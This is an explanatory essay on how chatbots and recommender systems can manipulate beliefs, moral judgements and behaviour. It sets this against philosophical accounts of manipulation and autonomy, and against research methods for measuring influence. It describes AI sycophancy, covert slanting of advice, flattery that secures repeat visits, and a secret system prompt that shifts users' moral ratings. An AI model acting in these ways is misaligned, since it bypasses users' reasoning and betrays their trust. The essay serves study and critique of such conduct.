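# Algorithmic manipulation of belief, moral judgement and behaviour by AI systems

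## What algorithmic manipulation is and the three forms it can take

Algorithmic manipulation occurs when software influences people's beliefs, moral judgements or behaviour by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. The software may be a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce text. It may also be a recommender system, which picks the posts, videos or products a person sees next. Before today's chatbots, concern about such influence focused first on targeted advertising and then, after 2016, on elections, when critics accused the data firm Cambridge Analytica of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their fears.

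Unlike advertisements, chatbots reply. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why this matters: a system can adjust its approach to each message, a long exchange lets it influence the user in steps too small to notice, and nobody reviews most of the conversations.

### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

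People often welcome influence, and some pay fitness coaches for it. A coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise is using rational persuasion, which is influence through reasons and evidence that the client can examine and reject. If the same coach shames the client about their body, that is manipulation, because the shame influences the client whether or not the coach's reasons are good. El-Sayed and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to separate the two in practice, since a single session may contain both.

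Deception is manipulation through a false belief. In an example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that their mother is coming to visit. The partner then reasons sensibly from a false premise. But manipulation does not require a lie. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a person can try to keep someone off a plane by talking about recent crashes that really happened.

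Coercion worsens the victim's options without interfering with their reasoning. A mugger with a knife makes handing over the wallet the only sensible choice, and the victim knows what is happening.

Nudging changes the setting of a choice without removing any options, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. Whether nudges are manipulative is disputed. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps people to think, but that the eye-level fruit plausibly is, because it is meant to work outside the customer's awareness. Defenders of nudging reply that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.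 Similarly, a chatbot has to put some consideration first in every answer, but that does not make every way of choosing it acceptable.

Manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices for reasons they can recognise as their own. Philosophers often divide autonomy into competence, the ability to think a choice through and act on it, and authenticity, which means endorsing the values that drove the choice. Susser and colleagues require only that a person could in principle examine their motives and endorse them, not that they examine every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous motives as "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces", so manipulation conflicts with autonomy by definition.

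*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm that influence can do. Process harm is the wrong done by the manner of influence, whatever its result. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when influence changes a belief or act against the person's interest. Either can occur without the other. For example, honest argument may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to, which is a bad outcome without any manipulation.

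### An invented example and the three forms

In this invented case, an office worker finds out that a colleague has claimed expenses for trips that never took place, and asks a chatbot whether to report it. Over the past months, the worker has told the same chatbot about covering for a sick teammate and about falling out with a friend who broke a confidence. The system infers from these remarks that loyalty matters a lot to the worker. It begins its answer with what colleagues owe one another, recommends talking to the colleague privately, and mentions the company's reporting line only in the last sentence. The worker is grateful and comes back the next evening, whereas more even-handed answers on other subjects had usually ended the conversation. The system's later replies praise the worker's loyalty more.

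Nothing in the answer is false, and a thoughtful friend might have given the same advice. The case is useful partly because it contains three different operations, none of which looks alarming on its own.

**Moral classification** is sorting people by their inferred moral values, character or conduct. Psychologists have long done something similar openly. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts as a test for AI models, has 30 questions that map onto five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. People who fill it in know that they are doing so. Classification is hidden when people do not know that it happens or what follows from it, and the office worker, who filled in no questionnaire, knows neither. Classification changes no opinion by itself,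 although it could still do harm if, say, the worker's employer obtained the result. It matters for manipulation because it can be used for personalisation, which means adapting a system's output to what is known or inferred about one user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which supports such adaptation, warns that a model that has learned someone's values and emotional weak points could tailor its appeals to them. Whether models can infer these traits well enough to do this, and whether it makes them more persuasive, are empirical questions.

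**Viewpoint control** is steering which opinions people meet or adopt by slanting what a system says, ranks or leaves out. In the example, the slant lies in the order and emphasis. It would be stronger if the answer never mentioned the reporting line, and the worker could not easily notice the omission. Carroll and colleagues argue that a search engine comes close to coercion when it hides results from people who depend on it, because it determines which options they have. With chatbots, it matters a good deal whether users know that the system is arguing for a position. In overt persuasion, the conversation is openly about one issue and the system argues for a side. Stealth persuasion means arguing for a position inside ordinary conversations without disclosing the aim. The worker, who asked for advice, would be subject to it if somebody had set the chatbot to discourage reports.

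**Behavioural conditioning** is changing how often a person does something by controlling the rewards that follow it. In the example, the chatbot rewards the worker with approval for returning. Susser and colleagues mention the ride-hailing company Lyft, which set its drivers game-like challenges and gave them stars and badges for completing them. A driver could work longer hours as a result without believing anything new. A distinctive feature of a system that learns is that the user's behaviour also rewards the system. The chatbot's praise encourages the worker to come back, and the worker's return teaches the chatbot to praise. If the worker gradually comes to want reassurance instead of advice, that is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that is caused by the system serving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, lists conditioning with hypnosis and subliminal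 advertising among the techniques whose power popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate.

Each form can occur without the others. A news feed can bury one side of a debate without any data on its readers' morals, and an app can award badges without promoting any opinion. The forms are most worrying in combination, because a system can use its classification of a user to choose how to slant information, and the user's reactions show which slant works.

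### Who or what does the influencing

The answer about the colleague could have come about in several ways, and they differ in who is responsible.

An operator may have an agenda. Suppose the employer provides the chatbot and wants to avoid a scandal over expenses. It can put that aim into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot and that users normally do not see. This takes little effort, as the experimental prompt reproduced in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) shows. The prompt casts the chatbot as an ethics coach "with neutral position" and then gives it the goal of subtly shifting how immoral the user rates an act.

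The influence may also come from a third party who uses a system that somebody else built and runs. The colleague could ask a chatbot for a message that will talk the worker out of reporting, and paste the result into an email. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who use generated text to get money or sensitive information out of people. The company behind the model may have forbidden such use and may never learn of it.

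Training can also produce manipulation that nobody intended. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of manipulation. Developers also train systems to raise some measure of human response, such as clicks, watch time or approval, and this strengthens any behaviour that raises the measure, manipulative or not. One familiar result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The company behind the worker's chatbot may have aimed only to increase return visits. Carroll and colleagues add that a system with an incentive to manipulate may still not do so, because it may never find the manipulative tactic or may have too little influence over people for the tactic to work.

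These sources overlap. For example, an operator who trains a chatbot to get users to return, without caring how it does so, has no plan to manipulate anyone but still contributes to any manipulation that results. Philosophers disagree about whether unintended influence should count as manipulation.

### How researchers measure influence

Researchers usually ask people for their opinion, expose them to the influence, and ask again. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked participants to rate their view of a topic from 0 to 100. Some participants then discussed the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges, and afterwards everyone rated their view again.

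People's answers can change without the influence under study, because they think the matter over or guess what the researcher hopes to see, so a before-and-after difference is not enough to measure its effect. Experiments therefore include a control group that goes through the same steps without that influence. For example, if the average rating rises by 12 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by 3 points in the control group (hypothetical figures), the chatbot's estimated effect is 9 points. What this estimate means depends on what the control group does. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, as the model did. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which may be a good deal less than its effect on someone who has read nothing.

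Researchers often report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy goes from 40% to 50%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, although the number of supporters has grown by a quarter. Researchers also use "points" for movement on a 0–100 scale, which is a different quantity. An average rating can rise by 5 points because everyone moved slightly or because a few people moved a long way, and in either case it may be that nobody switched sides.

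To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers can express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers in a group typically vary. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. On a 1–9 scale with an SD of 2, a shift of 0.4 points is also 0.2 SD, so the two effects are equally large relative to how much people's answers differ.

None of these numbers shows how the change came about, because a rating moves in the same way whether the chatbot gave good reasons or exploited guilt. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" and separately count how often the model used manipulative tactics. They also asked participants to commit to an action and to put money behind their final view, since participants lose nothing by moving a slider.

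### Three views of the problem

One view, which Susser and colleagues defend, is that covertly influencing a person's decisions violates their autonomy, even if it does no other harm and leaves them better off. A second view is that manipulation need not be hidden or intended. A teenager who openly nags for a new phone may be manipulating, and so may an algorithm that intends nothing. Several versions of this view judge influence by whether it leads people into mistakes or shows any concern for their reasons. The third view is that AI's power to manipulate is overstated. Bengio and colleagues list several grounds for this view, along with laboratory evidence against it. The grounds include that getting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it, that people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in an experiment, and that they hear competing opinions.

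The disagreement is partly about what manipulation is and why it is wrong, and partly about how much of it AI systems can achieve. Someone could consistently believe that covert influence is always wrong and that it seldom works. In the office worker's case, a defender of the autonomy view would object to any covert use of the worker's loyalty to sway them, whatever they then decided. Critics of the hiddenness test would ask whether the answer helped the worker see the reasons for and against reporting. A sceptic about AI's power would ask whether the worker, who already valued loyalty, would have kept quiet anyway.

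## The view that covert influence violates autonomy even when it does no other harm

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) compares two ways of influencing someone who loves martinis but knows they should not drink. One group of friends lines up the finest martinis in front of them, and they give in. Another group knows that this person worries about gaining weight, and posts articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person stays sober and never learns of the plan. The paper argues that only the second group is manipulative, even though it leads the person to the choice they themselves think better. The first group is a bad influence, but the drinker knows what is going on.

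### The argument step by step

The argument begins with open influence, which people can notice and weigh like any other fact when deciding what to do. For example, a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late can point out that customers shop later in summer, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who refuses. Even when she threatens them, the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account in their decision.

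Manipulation is different because it is hidden. In their shorter paper, Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden when the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They also require that the influence be intentional. People expect moods, habits and surroundings to affect them without their noticing, but they do not expect anyone to secretly meddle in their decisions.

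The usual way to keep an influence hidden is to exploit a weakness in how people decide. The weakness may be nearly universal, such as the tendency to follow the crowd, or specific to one person, such as a particular fear or money trouble. Susser and colleagues treat only hiddenness as essential, and exploiting weaknesses as a means to it. They consider influence aimed at one individual's weaknesses more worrying because it is more effective.

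Hidden influence can violate autonomy by leading people towards ends they have not chosen or by making them act for reasons that are not their own. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist's advertisement. They consider it unobjectionable to show the advertisement to every visitor to a health website, but manipulative to show it only to people whom the system suspects of depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. Someone who responds might benefit from treatment but would be mistaken about why they called at that moment. Nobody is free of outside influence, so autonomy on this view requires only that people be able to take account of it.

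This test separates practices that may feel equally unpleasant. Uber showed its drivers maps that mixed current demand for rides with predicted demand, which Susser and colleagues consider manipulative because it misled drivers about where they could earn more. Uber also lined up the next ride before the current one ended, and told drivers who were logging off that they were a few dollars short of a round figure. Susser and colleagues do not consider these two practices manipulative, because drivers could see what the company was doing. They would consider the reminders manipulative if Uber secretly timed them for when a driver's bills were due. Critics who think an open guilt trip can manipulate someone reject such verdicts.

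### Why digital systems make hidden influence easier

Susser and colleagues think manipulation is an old problem that information technology has made much worse, partly because companies now hold so much data about each person. A leaked Facebook document, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, described how the company could detect when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook replied that it did not use this information to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider such targeting manipulative "beyond any doubt", and leave open only whether Facebook did it.

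Digital systems can also act on what they learn. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) compares speed humps with Google Maps as ways of influencing drivers. A speed hump is a fixed nudge that slows every vehicle, including ambulances on their way to an emergency. Google Maps recommends a route, and if the driver ignores a turn, it calculates a new one from the car's position and live traffic data. Yeung calls the second kind a hypernudge, a nudge that is continually updated using data about the person and their surroundings.

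Information flows in three directions in a hypernudge. The person's behaviour changes the options they see next. Data about that behaviour also goes back to the company, which can use it for other purposes. Patterns in the whole population of users change what each individual sees, so a system can exploit a tendency the individual has never noticed in themselves. A single change to Facebook's ranking can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

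Google Maps seems harmless because the driver chooses the destination. Yeung is concerned with systems that work the same way but serve an end the company has chosen, such as keeping people on a site so that they see more advertisements. She calls these techniques extraordinarily powerful, but she infers this from how they work rather than measuring how much they change behaviour. She was writing about search results and news feeds, which select from existing material. A chatbot can go further because it writes the material and can adjust the reasons it gives as well as its recommendations.

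People rarely notice the settings in which they make choices online. Yeung cites 2015 figures showing that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so the ranking largely determined which ones they saw. Susser and colleagues compare familiar technology to glasses, which the wearer looks through and forgets about. Online influence is also harder to discover afterwards. In *Othello*, Emilia eventually exposes Iago's plot, but Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, observe that there are few Emilias online, and that people who do discover the influence may not know whom to blame.

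### Process harm and outcome harm

The autonomy view holds that covert influence causes process harm, a wrong done by the manner of influence, which is distinct from any harm in the outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and including Susser, build this view into their classification of harms. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, whatever the outcome, and that rational persuasion causes none.

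The hardest case for this view is the manipulator who means well and succeeds. Suppose a system secretly steers someone into eating better, exercising and working hard. Susser and colleagues accept that this person is better off in one sense, but argue that the system has also harmed them by making them a mystery to themselves. They compare this person to someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and finds it gone overnight. That person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to furnish his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants it to reflect his taste.

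The comparison with the lost habit shows that people want to understand changes in themselves, but it doesn't show that covert influence wrongs them, because a habit could vanish for some medical reason without anyone having wronged them. Scanlon's example is more persuasive. Many people care about making certain choices themselves, and someone who secretly makes such a choice for them takes away something they value, even if the result is good.

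Susser and colleagues claim that manipulation always does some harm, but they allow that a large enough benefit can justify it, as when it is the only way to save somebody's life. They also hold that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it affects how the target decides. This is hard to establish in any one case, so they prefer to judge practices by whether a reasonable person would expect them to manipulate. The autonomy view therefore depends partly on evidence about effects. Giving a slanted answer may be a manipulative practice even if the answer affects nobody's thinking, but in that case it has not reduced anyone's autonomy.

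El-Sayed and colleagues add practical reasons to consider process. Outcomes are hard to predict and vary from person to person. For example, encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulation also makes bad outcomes more likely, since people who cannot think a choice through are less able to protect their own interests. A company could accept these reasons without accepting any theory of autonomy. Rules that apply only when manipulation causes significant harm, such as the ban the European Commission had proposed at the time, do not cover cases where the only harm is process harm.

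El-Sayed and colleagues find little process harm in personalisation itself. Someone with a history of burnout has special reasons to take a break from work, and a system that mentions them appeals to that person's reasoning rather than bypassing it. Personalisation becomes dangerous when combined with a manipulative tactic, as when a system uses scare stories on a user it knows to be anxious. In the office worker's case, the system could legitimately discuss loyalty because the worker cares about it, but not use that concern to keep the worker from thinking about the reporting line.

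Their definition of manipulation covers output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It does not mention secrecy, so the idea of process harm could still hold even if secrecy turned out to be the wrong test.

### Can someone be manipulated and remain autonomous?

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues. They accept that online technologies influence people but dispute the step from manipulation to lost autonomy. They think the two are linked only as a matter of fact, as most bottles are plastic, and not by definition, as every bachelor is unmarried. In their view, someone who has shown that a technology manipulates people still has to show that it reduces their autonomy.

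Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped those goals, and prompts them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, so she meets the usual conditions for autonomy. Yet the app seems to have too much power over her life, and Klenk and Hancock conclude that it manipulates her.

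On Susser and colleagues' definition, the app does not manipulate Cordula, because she chose it for its effect on her and can see what it is doing. The example counts against their definition only for readers who already believe that open influence can be manipulative.

Klenk and Hancock also make a more general argument that is harder to answer. When a person endorses their reasons for acting, one can ask what led to that endorsement, what led to that in turn, and so on, and manipulation could have entered at any stage. If autonomy required a history free of manipulation, hardly anyone would have it, but if it does not, some manipulated people are autonomous. The would-be martini drinker may be one of them. The articles about calories were true, the person already cared about their weight, and they might still endorse the decision after learning of the plot. Susser and colleagues can say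 that the friends interfered with the decision process, but it is less clear that the person lost the capacity to make their own choices.

One can hold that such a person has been wronged without claiming that they are less autonomous. An abstract on Soziopolis, apparently that of Sophie Gibert's article *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, traces the wrong to people's rights against interference by others, rather than to rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. By analogy, a stranger who enters a house without permission wrongs the owner even if he tidies it. This version fits the martini case better, but it needs an account of which kinds of influence count as interference.

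### Democracy and markets

Elections and markets both rely on people's choices as evidence of what they want. Susser and colleagues write that autonomy "is writ small what democracy is writ large", since both are forms of self-government. If hidden influence produces votes, the result partly reflects the aims of whoever did the influencing. Likewise, a sale that depends on catching the buyer at a weak moment is poorer evidence of what the buyer wants. This complicates the long-standing defence of advertising that it informs buyers, whose choices then guide supply and prices.

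Yeung doubts that competition will solve the problem by leading users to leave a biased search engine for a better one. Users can hardly ever detect that a system has left out relevant information, so they have no reason to leave, and a handful of companies dominate the market anyway.

The social argument needs more evidence than the individual one. One successful case is enough to wrong a person, but hidden influence has to move many voters in the same direction to change an election. Susser and colleagues admit that nobody knows how effective Cambridge Analytica's methods were. They could reply that rival campaigns might cancel each other out and still leave many voters mistaken about why they voted as they did. That would damage self-government without changing the result, though the damage would be very hard to measure.

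### What separates a hidden slant from a shop's layout?

A supermarket may put the milk at the back so that customers have to walk past everything else. Most customers never think about this, and it presumably affects what they buy. If this is manipulation, so is much of ordinary commerce, and calling something manipulation becomes a much weaker objection.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of nudging, raised a similar problem when he asked whether a government that requires graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because people get by on reliable assumptions, and smokers understand roughly why the warnings are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoking, the smokers' assumption would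 be false and the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

This reply works fairly well for the supermarket case, since shoppers know that shops arrange goods to sell them. It also explains what is wrong with a chatbot that poses as a neutral ethics coach while following secret instructions to shift the user's moral judgements. The user assumes that it is trying to help them think, and the deception depends on that assumption. The user also cannot see what an answer has left out, whereas a shopper can look at the bottom shelf.

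A notice might supply the missing knowledge. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that healthier dishes are displayed most prominently to make customers more likely to choose them. She thinks this might remove the manipulation but would probably also weaken the nudge. She is more pessimistic about notices online. By one estimate she cites, reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Agreeing to the use of one's data also does not mean agreeing to be deceived. For example, a platform might disclose that its ranking serves its commercial interests without users learning that it favours certain political candidates.

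The difficulty for this reply is how much people have to know. If a rough idea is enough, a company could escape the charge of manipulation by letting it become common knowledge that its chatbot favours sponsors, even though users would be no better at spotting the slant in a particular answer. When Susser and colleagues discuss disclosure, they require much more, namely that people understand who is influencing them, by what strategy and why. Few supermarket customers know that much about the position of the milk, so by this standard the shop looks manipulative again. The shop treats everyone alike, but that does not change the result, because on their account manipulation does not require targeting.

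Susser and colleagues suggest in passing that manipulation may be a matter of degree, so that the less a target understands an influence, the more manipulative it is. The supermarket would then fall near the harmless end of the scale and the secretly instructed ethics coach near the opposite end. But hiddenness alone would no longer determine where acceptable influence stops, which matters most for intermediate cases, such as a shopping assistant whose users half suspect that it favours its owner's products.

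## The view that hiddenness and intention are the wrong tests

Some philosophers share the worry about autonomy but think hiddenness is the wrong test for manipulation. A common example is the guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous, and he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Michael Klenk (2021) takes this case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, and argues that the father manipulates Janice even though she can see what he is doing.

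### Open manipulation and unnoticed help

In another of Klenk's cases, two colleagues are competing for the same promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks, describes the pleasures of being drunk, and does not hide his aim. During a stressful period she relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion. Klenk considers this plainly manipulative. Susser and colleagues would presumably disagree, because they think that friends who openly tempt a drinker with martinis are only a bad influence.

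Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably does have to be covert, and they could defend that view by classing an influence that someone knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they do not. This might work for Janice, since her father attaches a bad consequence to her trip. It works less well for Zaire, an online marketer in another of Klenk's examples. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how such targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt whether she should remain childless. She has not accepted the influence, and the advertisements contain no threat.

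An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. A nurse who assists in an operation affects the patient without the patient noticing, and nobody would call that manipulation. Klenk mentions the nurse only in a footnote, and the example is a weak objection to Susser and colleagues, who can reply that the nurse is not trying to hide anything.

Klenk also has an argument that relies less on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in the more expensive model. He would then be manipulating her only if she didn't notice the appeal to her pride. Klenk objects that this makes the nature of the salesman's act depend on the customer. The requirement also implies that victims who could have noticed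 are partly to blame, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

Susser and colleagues could fairly reply that "manipulate", like "rob", may apply only when the attempt succeeds. Someone who catches a pickpocket in time keeps their wallet, but the pickpocket has still done something wrong. Susser and colleagues can likewise condemn the salesman's method as a manipulative practice, even if this customer notices it. But the reply does not help with Janice and Zaire, who notice the influence and are swayed anyway.

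### Influence that does not care about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On his definition, a manipulator meets two conditions:

- The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Janice's father meets both conditions. He wants her to stay at home, and he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her anything about New York. If he had gone through the crime figures with her so that she could see the danger for herself, he would not have manipulated her, even if she had cancelled the trip.

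The carelessness concerns the method, not the person's welfare. Parents who trick a small child into going to bed may know that the child has good reason to sleep, but they did not choose the trick to show the child that reason, so they are manipulating the child. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level purely because it works is also manipulating customers. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

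One can apply the definition to software by asking why its designers chose a feature. Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if they revealed no reason to meditate. Two companies could therefore send identical messages while only one manipulates its users. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which company is manipulating, but internal records could help, for instance if they showed that a team kept a reminder only because it increased daily use.

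Like the hidden-influence account in the supermarket case, Klenk's definition may cover too much, since sellers seldom care whether their methods reveal a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this and replies that "manipulation" should be a morally neutral term, and that whether a given case is wrong needs a separate argument. The reply is consistent, but someone who objects to a chatbot's slant would have to show first that it is manipulative and then that the manipulation is wrong, and Klenk's definition helps only with the first step.

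### Manipulation as an induced mistake

Whereas Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude, the philosopher Robert Noggle looks at what the manipulator tries to bring about in the target. In a 1996 paper, which he summarises in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines manipulation as the attempt to induce faulty mental states. A belief is faulty if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. This explains why deception and guilt trips both count as manipulation, since one produces a false belief and the other produces undeserved guilt.

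In the 1996 version, the standards are those of the influencer. A preacher who terrifies people about a hell he believes in does not manipulate them, because he thinks their fear is appropriate. This version is hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether the model has any view of its own about how much fear or loyalty a situation calls for. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, which avoid that question but require somebody to decide, for example, how much loyalty the office worker owes the colleague.

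Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager can wear a parent down by asking for a phone forty times without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle, in *Manipulation* (2025), therefore broadens the account to cover all influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state or a weak-willed choice, in which someone acts against their own better judgement. A parent who gives in and buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea makes the second kind of mistake.

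The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned, with some reason, whether pressure works in this way. A parent might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, which is not obviously a mistake. The best reply is probably that the teenager has then only made refusal more unpleasant, which is closer to hard bargaining than to manipulation. Many people would still call it manipulation.

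Cohen himself thinks no definition of manipulation will cover every case. He describes manipulation as treating a person like a mechanism to be operated, and thinks influences resemble this to different degrees, depending on features such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency. The dispute continues. *Manipulation: A Debate*, by De Marco and Davies, introduces a 2026 exchange in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other's books.

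### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

All these accounts were developed with human manipulators in mind. A ranking algorithm may have no purpose of its own, and its designers may have wanted only clicks. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, illustrates the problem with an invented social media site called Sharely. One evening Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her own life. Sharely then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. The site's algorithm has learned that users like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

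Now suppose that Alice's friend Brandon happens to invite her to the same concert at the same moment. Her decision may be just as poor, but Brandon does not manipulate her, because he knows nothing about her mood. This suggests that manipulation requires an intention, or at least some relevant attitude. But Graff argues that it is hard to find one at Sharely:

- Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions over and above those of its members. Even if it can, its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of what they are.
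- Individual employees may each be unable to foresee what the whole product does to users, and people cannot intend what they do not foresee.
- Whether the algorithm has intentions is so controversial that a case against the company should not depend on it.

This may be too pessimistic about the company. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator intend to get someone to do something and show too little concern for them as an agent. The manipulator need not think of it as manipulation. A company that wants clicks and does not care how it gets them seems to meet both Baron's requirements and Klenk's two conditions. The harder cases are effects that nobody wanted, such as the office worker's silence about the expenses if the chatbot's developers were only trying to increase return visits.

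One response is to define manipulation by the influence alone. Barnhill defines it as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, usually against the person's interest, and leaves open whether the manipulator must intend this. But on such a definition, almost anything can manipulate. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection on online manipulation, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues imagine a superstitious woman who mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack and anxiously steps around it. The mud causes a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it does not manipulate her.

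Pepp and colleagues exclude the mud by requiring that the behaviour behind a manipulative influence occur partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud's resemblance to a crack frightens people, but that effect is not why the mud looks as it does. Brandon's invitation also fails the condition, because he would have sent it whatever mood Alice was in. Sharely's algorithm meets it, because the algorithm shows party photos before concert advertisements partly because that order has worked on similar users. Behaviour can meet this condition without anyone intending anything. A trained system can therefore manipulate people if training has strengthened a response because of its effect on them.

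Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction but objects that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. This problem is serious for single outputs but less so for patterns across many outputs. Developers could train two copies of a chatbot, one rewarded for return visits and one not, and compare how often each praises the user's loyalty. If only the first did so often, they would have good evidence that the reward caused the praise, even if they couldn't explain any single reply.

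Pepp and colleagues leave open whether "manipulation" already has this meaning. They also consider the possibility that talk of manipulative machines is loose, like saying that a thermometer "tells" us the temperature. They prefer to ask which concept of manipulation would be most useful, and they favour one that does not require intention. This is partly because regulators would not have to judge what is going on in anyone's mind, and partly because the concept picks out sources of repeated influence rather than one-off influences, which there is little point in regulating.

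### Testing a machine for incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues examine four features that existing definitions of manipulation mention, without choosing a definition. They ask how researchers could look for each feature in an AI system whose designers did not set out to manipulate anyone.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can study this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that connects the system's decisions to their effects and to its reward. Suppose a recommender shows a user some posts, *a*₁, and receives a reward, *r*₁, if the user engages with them. The posts also change the user's state, *s*₂, such as their mood and interests, which affects the next reward, *r*₂. If the system is trained to maximise *r*₁ + *r*₂, the graph has a path from *a*₁ through *s*₂ to *r*₂, so the system can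 increase its total reward by changing the user's state. If it is trained to maximise only *r*₁, changing *s*₂ does not increase the reward that counts. The method depends on drawing the right graph, which is difficult when a person's beliefs are hard to separate from their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends to influence someone if it can be understood as planning how the influence will serve an objective, whether or not it is conscious. One proposed test is whether the system had alternatives, could foresee the result and stood to benefit from it. Another is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. For instance, if users began to return for blunt advice instead of praise, a system that planned for return visits should become blunter. These tests are hard to run because researchers often cannot tell what a model foresees, and nobody has agreed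 on how much planning counts as intent. But under a definition that leaves intent out, a system that tried a harmful tactic once at random would count as manipulative.

To measure covertness, researchers could ask users whether they know how the system is trying to influence them, but users may be wrong, and the question may prompt them to say that they noticed something. Testing whether users can predict what the system will do would be more objective. Researchers also have to specify what users must know for the influence not to count as covert. Someone may know that an algorithm ranks their feed without knowing what its developers trained it to achieve.

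Comparing people before and after they use a recommender cannot establish harm or persuasion, so some researchers try to estimate how people would have changed without it. But the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the choice can affect the result. Deciding which changes are harmful also requires a value judgement, especially in politics. One partial solution is to ask people in advance how much they want to use a service, and later whether they approve of how they have changed.

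An obvious objection to this approach is that it doesn't settle whether a system is manipulative when it has only two of the four features. Carroll and colleagues reply that precautions such as audits should not have to wait for an agreed definition. The features also call for different remedies. Better explanations, for example, reduce covertness but leave the incentive in place.

### A right to one's own reasons

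Graff goes further and sets aside whether the influence is manipulation. He proposes that online influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares this to negligence. Someone who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even without meaning harm, and even if nobody can prove that the asbestos caused any one tenant's cancer.

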